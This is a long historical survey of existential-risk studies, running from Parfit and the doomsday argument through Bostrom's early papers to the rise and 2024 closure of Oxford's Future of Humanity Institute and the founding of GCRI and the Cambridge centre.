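A year after the nuclear-winter campaign, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) ended his book *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

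One percent of the world's population was then nearly 50 million people, perhaps enough to rebuild. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors' descendants recovered, nearly all of history could still lie ahead. Carl Sagan made a similar point when he estimated that 500 trillion people might yet be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. Parfit added that one need not be a utilitarian to agree. Utilitarians would regret the happiness lost if humanity died out, while people who care more about science, art and justice could expect the greatest achievements to come later.

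Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his comparison to members of the British public, with 80 percent dead instead of 99. Of the 213 who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23 percent saw the bigger difference between near-extinction and extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent in a group reminded of the long future that survivors could have, and to 77 percent in a group that read about a utopian future. Many people apparently overlook the future until someone mentions it, though half still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder.

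### The doomsday argument

Parfit gave a reason to care about extinction but did not estimate its likelihood. The philosopher John Leslie took up that question in *The End of the World* (1996), which surveyed dangers including nuclear war, disease, nanotechnology and particle accelerators. He also defended the astrophysicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument that we should expect extinction sooner than we would from these dangers alone.

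Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, so that someone born now is roughly number 100 billion, and that humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 100 trillion. Leslie asks each of us to reason as if we were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being number 100 billion is then 1 in 200 billion if humanity ends early and 1 in 100 trillion if it lasts, so it is 500 times higher if humanity ends early.

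Someone who has studied the dangers might give the early ending a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 turns these odds into 500 to 99, so the probability rises to 500/599, or about 83 percent, even though this person has learned nothing new about bombs or viruses.

Dennis Dieks made the main reply in 1992, arguing that our existence is also evidence. If 100 trillion people will live, each of us has 500 times as many chances to be among them, so our existence favours the long future by a factor of 500. This exactly cancels the doomsday factor and leaves the original 1 percent. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption.

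The reply also has an awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines physicists about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption could tell them that the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

Bostrom rejects the assumption, but he doesn't accept the doomsday conclusion either. He wrote in 2002 that the argument might be sound in theory but that some of its conditions did not hold in our case. One difficulty is deciding whom to include in the random draw. If the draw excludes our technologically enhanced descendants, "humanity" might end only because people had turned into something else.

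The field never depended on resolving the dispute over the doomsday argument. Leslie himself put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 30 percent, far below what the argument can produce with suitable numbers.

### Transhumanists and Bill Joy

Bostrom had written his doctoral thesis on this kind of reasoning, and he was also a prominent transhumanist. Transhumanists had formed a community in the late 1980s and 1990s, much of it online. Many of them hoped that microscopic machines would cure ageing and that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would solve most other problems. They took these technologies seriously when few academics did, and some noticed that the same technologies could kill everyone.

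In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Its *Journal of Transhumanism* later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published his paper on existential risks in 2002, when he was at Yale. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 to the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation devoted to nanotechnology. In a post on its website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the institute might turn the paper into a Foresight white paper.

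Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was the transhumanists' word for a period of extremely fast technological change, and the founders originally wanted to hasten it by building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky soon began to worry about what such a system might do, and in 2001 he wrote a long document on how to make one friendly.

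The institute must have existed before 2005, the founding date Beard and Torres give, because Bostrom's paper cites the 2001 document from its website. They may have chosen 2005 because the institute moved to Silicon Valley that year. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did not share the transhumanists' hopes. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, is the best-known warning about these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large factories. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would mainly take knowledge and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group could do damage that had once required a state. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

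Bostrom, who thanked Joy in his paper, shared his fear but doubted that a ban would work. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can succeed even if a few people cheat, but a single release of self-replicating robots might be fatal. He proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because he thought it could help with the other dangers. He also thought that, as a last resort, states should be ready to attack a country that insisted on developing lethal nanotechnology without safeguards.

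### Bostrom's paper of 2002

Beard and Torres have good reason to date the field from Bostrom's paper, even though Asimov and Leslie had each already written a book covering many dangers. Earlier writers had mostly worried about extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom asked whether an event would permanently ruin humanity's potential, which gave him a reason to study extinction alongside disasters that kill nobody. He divided these risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

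| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal and oil are gone |
| Shriek | People become posthuman, but in a very narrow and undesirable way | One person's mind, copied onto a computer, takes over and remakes the world to suit itself |
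| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends time on play or other "unproductive" activities |

"Posthuman" here describes people whom technology has given much longer lives and much greater mental and physical abilities, so the classes depend on transhumanism. A peaceful farming society that lived happily for a million years without becoming posthuman would count as a crunch, and readers who don't share Bostrom's hopes for enhancement may reasonably deny that this is a disaster. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, makes the opposite objection that Bostrom set the threshold far too high, so that planetary violence and mass suffering count for less if humanity survives them.

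The transhumanists' influence also shows in Bostrom's rough ranking of bangs by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone turns it off third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, engineered viruses fifth, and asteroids tenth. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no date by which the disaster might happen, so nobody can really check it.

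Bostrom was more convincing when he explained why these risks need separate study. Engineers make cars safer by examining crashes, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Each country also has too little incentive to pay for prevention, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and guessed that a million dollars would vastly increase the amount of research.

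Bostrom proposed a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Every action has extinction as its worst case, because some cosmic accident might destroy us tomorrow whatever we do. Bostrom joked that under maximin we should all start partying, since the rule would favour whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near.

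Maxipok avoids this result but doesn't distinguish between better and worse okay outcomes. Suppose one policy gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster but makes everyone poor for centuries, while another gives an 89.9 percent chance and makes everyone rich. By maxipok, the first policy is better. Bostrom presented it only as a rule of thumb, since people clearly have moral aims besides preventing the end of the world.

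### The calculation in "Astronomical Waste"

A year later, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how much humanity might lose. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation would use the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to power computers that simulate human minds.

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- Computers around each star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, or 10^55 in all.
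- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, so the computers could run 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once.

If each simulated mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer a second. Bostrom also did the calculation for biological humans. If 10 billion can live around an average star, the supercluster can hold 10^23, and each second of delay means more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

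This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose colonisation has a probability *p* of succeeding and would then produce the same value every year for *L* years. Humanity can delay it by *d* years and use the time to raise the probability of success by one percentage point. The delay is worth it until (*p* + 0.01)(*L* − *d*) falls to *pL*, which happens when:

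*d* = 0.01*L* / (*p* + 0.01)

If the available time is a billion years, a one-percentage-point gain that makes success certain is worth a delay of 10 million years. A gain from 50 to 51 percent is worth almost 20 million. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom could say that a one-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on his phrase "astronomical waste", later writers typically use it for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

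The number of future lives could be enormous even without galactic colonies or conscious simulated minds, both of which critics can easily doubt. If 10 billion people lived on Earth in every century for the next billion years, there would be 10^17 lives.

The moral premise is easier to challenge. Bostrom counts a happy life that never begins as a loss, much like a death. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, held that we should be "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a view like his, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to people who already exist. Bostrom calculated that it would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, and he compared this loss to the harm from poverty and disease. People who hold this view and hope that technology will let them live for millions of years have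 a reason to speed up its development, because they might die of old age during a long delay.

In a later talk, Parfit called principles that give no weight to future people who are never born "deeply mistaken", but he conceded that they were not obviously false. His comparison of the two wars depends on weaker assumptions than Bostrom's calculation, since it also appeals to people who value future achievements more than the number of lives.

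The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged a different premise, that a civilisation which survives the present dangers will last for an enormously long time. If humanity instead faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 19 percent adds about five years. Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion answer that the risk would fall once people spread across many stars, because one disaster could hardly kill them all. That is plausible for asteroids and plagues, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people to other stars.

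### Rees, Posner and the 2008 conference

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was one of two eminent outsiders who brought the subject to readers who had probably never heard of transhumanism. He published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He worried especially about small groups causing disasters by accident or design, and he backed this worry with a public bet on bioterrorism. He gave civilisation about a 50 percent chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this number has little scientific value, though they credit it with drawing attention to the subject. It is not comparable with Bostrom's 25 percent, because Rees did not calculate it from a model and was writing about the survival of present civilisation.

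In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks. One was a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, which some people feared might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Posner valued the loss of humanity at 600 trillion dollars, a deliberately low figure, and supposed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. The expected cost was therefore 60 million dollars a year, enough to affect the decision to run the collider. The real risk was probably much lower, because cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions in nature. But Posner had shown that ordinary policy analysis could justify taking extinction seriously without including 10^38 simulated people in the calculation.

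In July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute brought specialists on the various hazards to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, calls the meeting an important milestone in building an academic community. AI was one of several topics, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and the organisers surveyed participants about the chance of extinction.

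Bostrom and Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* appeared the same year. It grouped the hazards into those from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, and specialists wrote most of the chapters. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek wrote about accelerator accidents, Joseph Cirincione about nuclear war and Yudkowsky about AI. Rees wrote the foreword and Posner a chapter on public policy.

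The broader subject allowed contributions from people whom the 2002 paper would have excluded. In that paper, Bostrom dismissed supervolcanoes as too unlikely to cause human extinction, but the book has a chapter on them by the geologist Michael Rampino. A geologist could contribute without expecting an eruption to kill everyone, and without any opinion on posthumans. The institute needed outside contributors because it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first few years.

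## What did the Future of Humanity Institute do, and why did Oxford close it?

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift the university had ever received. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues to study the future of humanity for three years. According to institute legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors. The journalist Tom Ough could not confirm the story, and Bostrom told him there was no single turning point (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*).

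The institute was planned as a three-year project but lasted almost nineteen years. Oxford placed it in the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked. That seemed natural when the institute had four people, but much less so when it had forty.

### From three researchers to forty

In the early years, the researchers had to study whatever they could get grants for. The European Union paid for work on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. The reinsurance company Amlin, which insures other insurers, wanted to know whether its industry relied too heavily on a few shared models of catastrophe risk. If one model were wrong, many companies might get into trouble at once, much as banks had in 2008. The institute produced a scoring system for this danger in 2015, then passed the subject to other researchers. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit, and admits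 that the institute wrote some of its many early papers mainly to satisfy funders.

He lists these main sources of money:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
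| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council, for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total a little over £4 million for about a decade. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was roughly three times as much, and the donation behind it was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. The success of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped attract this money. The institute used it to set up a team on biological risks, a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, and its offices were so full that people stood through research meetings.

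The institute left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring, and later stopped the hiring altogether.

### Whiteboards and short contracts

Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and as the institute grew richer they felt less pressure to publish in journals. They held very few planning meetings and spent much of their time arguing in front of whiteboards.

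Most new researchers got contracts of two or three years, and the institute offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of them. Sandberg explains that Oxford finds it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people. He thinks this favored people who loved the work rather than careerists, though it presumably also favored people who could afford to be out of a job in two years.

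The institute often took up a neglected subject, showed that it could be researched, and left it to others once the field was established. For example, it held a workshop in 2007 on copying a human brain into software, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a list of the technical advances this would take. Neuroscientists and microscope engineers elsewhere did most of the later work. The institute largely stopped studying human enhancement around 2010, partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. A programme on future technology produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk from automation. This research continued elsewhere in Oxford.

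### How likely is nature to kill everyone?

One of the institute's best results is an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives this limit from how long humans have already survived. The limit therefore includes natural hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known risks would leave out.

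If natural hazards have the same probability *μ* of causing our extinction every year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If *μ* were 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If *μ* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been e^(−2.3), or 10 percent, so a higher rate is unlikely but possible. These two annual rates amount to extinction risks of about 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent per century.

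The researchers also derived a limit of 1 in 870,000 by counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. This limit is less convincing because several species of *Homo* died out during that time, and a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. That rate is well below the first two limits but above the third.

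Survivorship bias could undermine the method. A species can date its own fossils only if it has lasted long enough to develop science, so even in a very dangerous world, anyone doing this calculation would belong to a species that had survived by luck.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this with several models. In one model, science could appear at any time. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years and science took a million years to develop on average, nearly all species would die out first. The few that developed science would typically do so within about 1,000 years, because hardly any would last longer. Their scientists would therefore find a history far shorter than our 200,000 years. In this model, survivorship bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

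The limits fail if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, say 195,000 years, because then no species could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. This is reasonable evidence that human development did not follow a fixed timetable, though early art doesn't prove that early science was possible.

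Later work also suggests that natural risks are low. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone. The enormous lava flows linked to several mass extinctions happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

The method does not work for nuclear weapons, because people have had them for less than a century. To compare natural and human-made risks, the researchers used President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for nature. However, "one in a thousand" is only a supposition. If the figure were one in ten thousand, the risk that year would fall below the most cautious limit but still exceed 1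 in 87,000. The paper gives good evidence that natural risks are small, but its claim that human-made risks are larger depends much more on guesswork.

### One in a trillion

Some hypothetical disasters would destroy the whole planet, such as a change in the nature of empty space that spread at almost the speed of light. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often such disasters might happen. Earth's survival alone can't settle this, because if Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. They used the date of Earth's formation instead. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before the disasters reached them. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

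An earlier safety report on the Brookhaven collider concluded that natural particle collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to set off a disaster of this kind. The annual risk from accelerators should therefore be below one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, Posner's expected cost for the collider falls from $60 million a year to $600.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg later explained that such tiny numbers are hard to trust because the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far larger than the risk being calculated. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 in a million if it did. This possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in a billion, which is a thousand times the calculated figure and raises Posner's expected cost to about 600,000 dollars.

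Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She objected to studying each risk separately when the same institutions and incentives contribute to many of them. The extinction-rate paper stands up well to the charge of low quality, because its assumptions are explicit and other people can check the calculations. Her objection to studying risks separately is stronger. As the paper acknowledges, modern travel might turn a disease that once threatened a single region into a global danger, and a long record of survival without aeroplanes can't rule that out.

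### The Centre for the Governance of AI

In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined the institute to start a programme on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that steer the development of AI. His team published a research agenda in 2018. The same year Jeffrey Ding, a team member, wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that challenged several common beliefs about China's competition with the United States. Other members proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely if a few companies made extraordinary profits from it.

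The programme became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. The quarrel with the administration, which was part of the reason for the team's departure, was already threatening the rest of the institute.

### The freeze

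Staff had anticipated some of the trouble. In 2019 they drew up a list of existential risks to the institute itself and voted on them. Many suggested administrative obstruction, and some mentioned a hiring freeze.

By then even small tasks could take a lot of work. In one case, the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, but it still took 308 emails before the institute could spend the money. One of its administrators jokingly turned this into a unit of work called "the Oxford".

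In late 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. The institute relied on short contracts, so it was bound to shrink quickly once it could no longer routinely replace researchers whose contracts ended.

Slow administration also hindered work during the pandemic. The researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, and donors offered money to expand it to the whole world. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

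The institute then asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more independence. Staff told Ough that this annoyed the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and neglected relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with staff and some allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

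By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level. The institute had also moved to a building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This tied it more closely to the effective altruism movement shortly before the collapse of FTX damaged the movement's reputation.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur to describe how he expected others to interpret it. He released the email because he had learned that Émile Torres was likely to release it. In an accompanying apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but said that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Many people, including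 some of his own staff, found the apology inadequate.

Oxford suspended Nick Bostrom, opened an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. A few months later, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The researcher Lewis Hammond learned about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

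### Why did Oxford close it?

The institute blamed the philosophy faculty. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted a statement on the institute's website that referred to "increasing administrative headwinds". Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" in a comment reprinted by the Oxford Times, and noted that most of his researchers were not philosophers even though they worked in a philosophy faculty.

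Oxford gave no real reason in its public statement. It said only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

These two accounts differ less than they first appear to, since both describe a philosophy faculty struggling to administer an organisation that had outgrown it, with far more outside money and a very different idea of good research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

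The dates do not support scandal as the original cause of the closure. The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public, and most of the decline in staff had happened by then. Some newspapers nevertheless emphasised scandal. The *Guardian*'s headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", although Musk had made only one donation, and the article recounted the controversies surrounding effective altruism.

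Either scandal might still have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says that when he asked, Oxford told him the email had played no part. Only his account supports this, but the university has not contradicted him, and its investigation had cleared him by then. Links to effective altruism were evidently not enough to get an institute closed. The Global Priorities Institute, which did more conventional academic work, belonged to the same faculty and employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, yet it outlasted Bostrom's institute.

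The institute also caused some of its own problems. Sandberg concedes that it did not invest enough in university politics, sent messages that other parts of the university took badly, and failed to reorganise properly as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of its own email system and by travelling without risk assessments. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that they once bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Many small irritations like these would have left the faculty with little goodwill when Bostrom wanted exceptions to its rules.

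The best-supported explanation for the closure is a long administrative conflict that both sides made worse. The faculty's reason for imposing the freeze in 2020 remains unclear. Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that such measures were meant to stifle the institute, but they could not know the faculty's motives. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered detailed questions by repeating its public statement.

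To resolve the institute's problems, senior staff had considered hiring a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university as Dafoe's team had done. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

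### Where its people went

The Centre for the Governance of AI is the institute's most direct successor. Dozens of the institute's former researchers now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Jan Leike, for example, later helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He then led AI safety research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

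Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safer AI, and Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, continued to study AI strategy. Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School in late 2024. According to Ough, Ord and several former colleagues had joined Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, by 2025. Forethought, where MacAskill also works, has no formal connection with the university.

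Within four months of the closure, the Faculty of Philosophy announced a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford intended it as a replacement, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The lab had entirely new staff and drew much more on classical philosophy than FHI had. Others proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. Bostrom left academic life and told Ough that he was in no hurry to return.

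## Which other research centres were founded, in Britain, the United States and elsewhere?

Other research centres operated alongside Oxford's institute for most of its existence. Two American researchers founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. A philosopher, an astronomer and a programmer started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. In 2017 an engineer started the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to work on feeding people through years without enough sunlight. Smaller groups appeared in Sweden, Germany, China, Kenya, New Zealand and elsewhere. Some people at these centres shared Oxford's priorities, while others thought the field focused too much on the events that might strike humanity and too little on the weaknesses that would make those events fatal.

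### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum, a geographer by training, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. They set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) as a think tank to connect academic research with decisions in government and industry. GCRI operates under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends its charitable status to projects too small to stand alone. Its sponsor was Blue Marble Space and later Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs.

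Baum typically studies all the risks together, a method he presented at Cambridge in a talk summarised in CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. He aims to estimate the total risk and find the most worrying parts of it, using numbers where possible and qualitative reasoning elsewhere. The main argument for this method is that reducing one risk can increase another. For example, nuclear explosives could deflect an asteroid, but relying on them for this would give a country a reason to keep them. Baum published an analysis of that trade-off in 2019.

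Baum's most controversial paper, from 2015, was about nuclear winter. Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons to deter attacks, so they are unlikely to give them up just because smoke from a nuclear war might cause a famine. Baum asked whether they could deter one another without risking nuclear winter. He estimated that the world, which then had more than 15,000 nuclear weapons, could safely keep about 50, and he looked for other weapons to replace the rest. The candidates he tentatively found most promising included non-contagious biological weapons, such as anthrax.

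An international treaty bans biological weapons, and the suggestion caused an argument that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* turned into a published debate. Baum (2026) records in *Updates*, a running log of his work, that the paper was shortlisted for its journal's annual prize and that he later told the story on stage at a pre-Halloween event about fear. The paper shows what his method can do, since few specialists in either nuclear or biological weapons would have compared the two so directly. It also shows how easily an integrated assessment can leave out a consequence. If respectable states began making anthrax again, the taboo against germ warfare would weaken, and some other state might work on diseases that do spread.

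GCRI's less provocative work includes a 2018 model of the probability of nuclear war, which covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. In one incident, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear climbing a fence at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, set off an alarm that nearly caused nuclear-armed fighters to take off from Volk Field in Wisconsin.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was founded to study every risk, but donors were more willing to fund work on AI. In 2015 it won a grant from an AI safety programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. A few years later it tried to raise $1.5 million to pay its three leaders for three years. It had $250,000 at the time, for work on AI, and the $250,000 it announced for 2020 was also for AI. By June 2022 it had also received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*.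 These sums are much smaller than the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave Oxford in 2018.

GCRI's core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. Barrett left in late 2024 for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum as the only member. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that he had considered closing the institute. He partly blamed a "siloed environment" in which people preferred work on single risks, but took full responsibility for the institute's size and admitted there was a lot he should have done long before.

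He kept it open. By August 2026 he had published a report with four co-authors on how armed forces affect catastrophic risks, and a series of articles on democracy. In an unusual criticism of his own profession, Baum (2026) writes on his website that experts like him have weakened democracy by giving neutral advice directly to officials, which leaves out ordinary citizens, and that they should help citizens organise instead. His main example is the American campaign for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he says helped end the Cold War, though historians still disagree about how much it contributed. He concedes that citizens can campaign for the wrong thing, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

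### The Cambridge centre

Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The year before, Price, the university's new Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price had never met anyone so worried about AI who also knew so much about software. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had been warning about catastrophes since *Our Final Century*.

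The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had famous founders well before it had a research staff. Jaan Tallinn gave some of the first money. The centre hired most of its early researchers from 2015 onwards, with large grants from funders such as the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which grew out of an investor's fortune and has no particular connection with effective altruism. Cambridge put the centre under an interdisciplinary humanities institute rather than a single faculty, so nobody expected its ecologists and lawyers to publish like philosophers. It now belongs to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two centres for the study of AI.

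In January 2025 CSER listed more than 15 full-time staff, including administrators. The director was Matthew Connelly, a historian who had earlier written a book on the population-control movement, including the Indian sterilisation campaign of the 1970s. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning group, recommended a $1 million grant to the centre and paid for five years of the director's salary, from July 2023 to mid-2028. According to the institute's page about the grant, *University of Cambridge*, the centre could not have recruited a director without this help. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge was still inviting the public to donate, in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

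The centre has had a modest direct influence on politics. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan studied how various countries represent the interests of future generations and recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group on the subject in Britain. They launched one in January 2018. Such groups let members of both Houses of Parliament meet and invite speakers, but they can't make laws.

### From hazards to whole systems

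Baum and many of the Cambridge researchers belong to the field's systems wave. They came to think that a list of hazards explains only part of the danger, because an event that ruins one society can merely inconvenience another.

Beard and Torres identify *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) as an early example of this thinking. Baum had spent a few weeks in Kyoto in 2012 with Itsuki Handoh, who models the Earth's natural systems at Japan's Research Institute for Humanity and Nature. They wrote the paper after noticing that two groups of researchers were working on threats to the whole planet without using each other's ideas.

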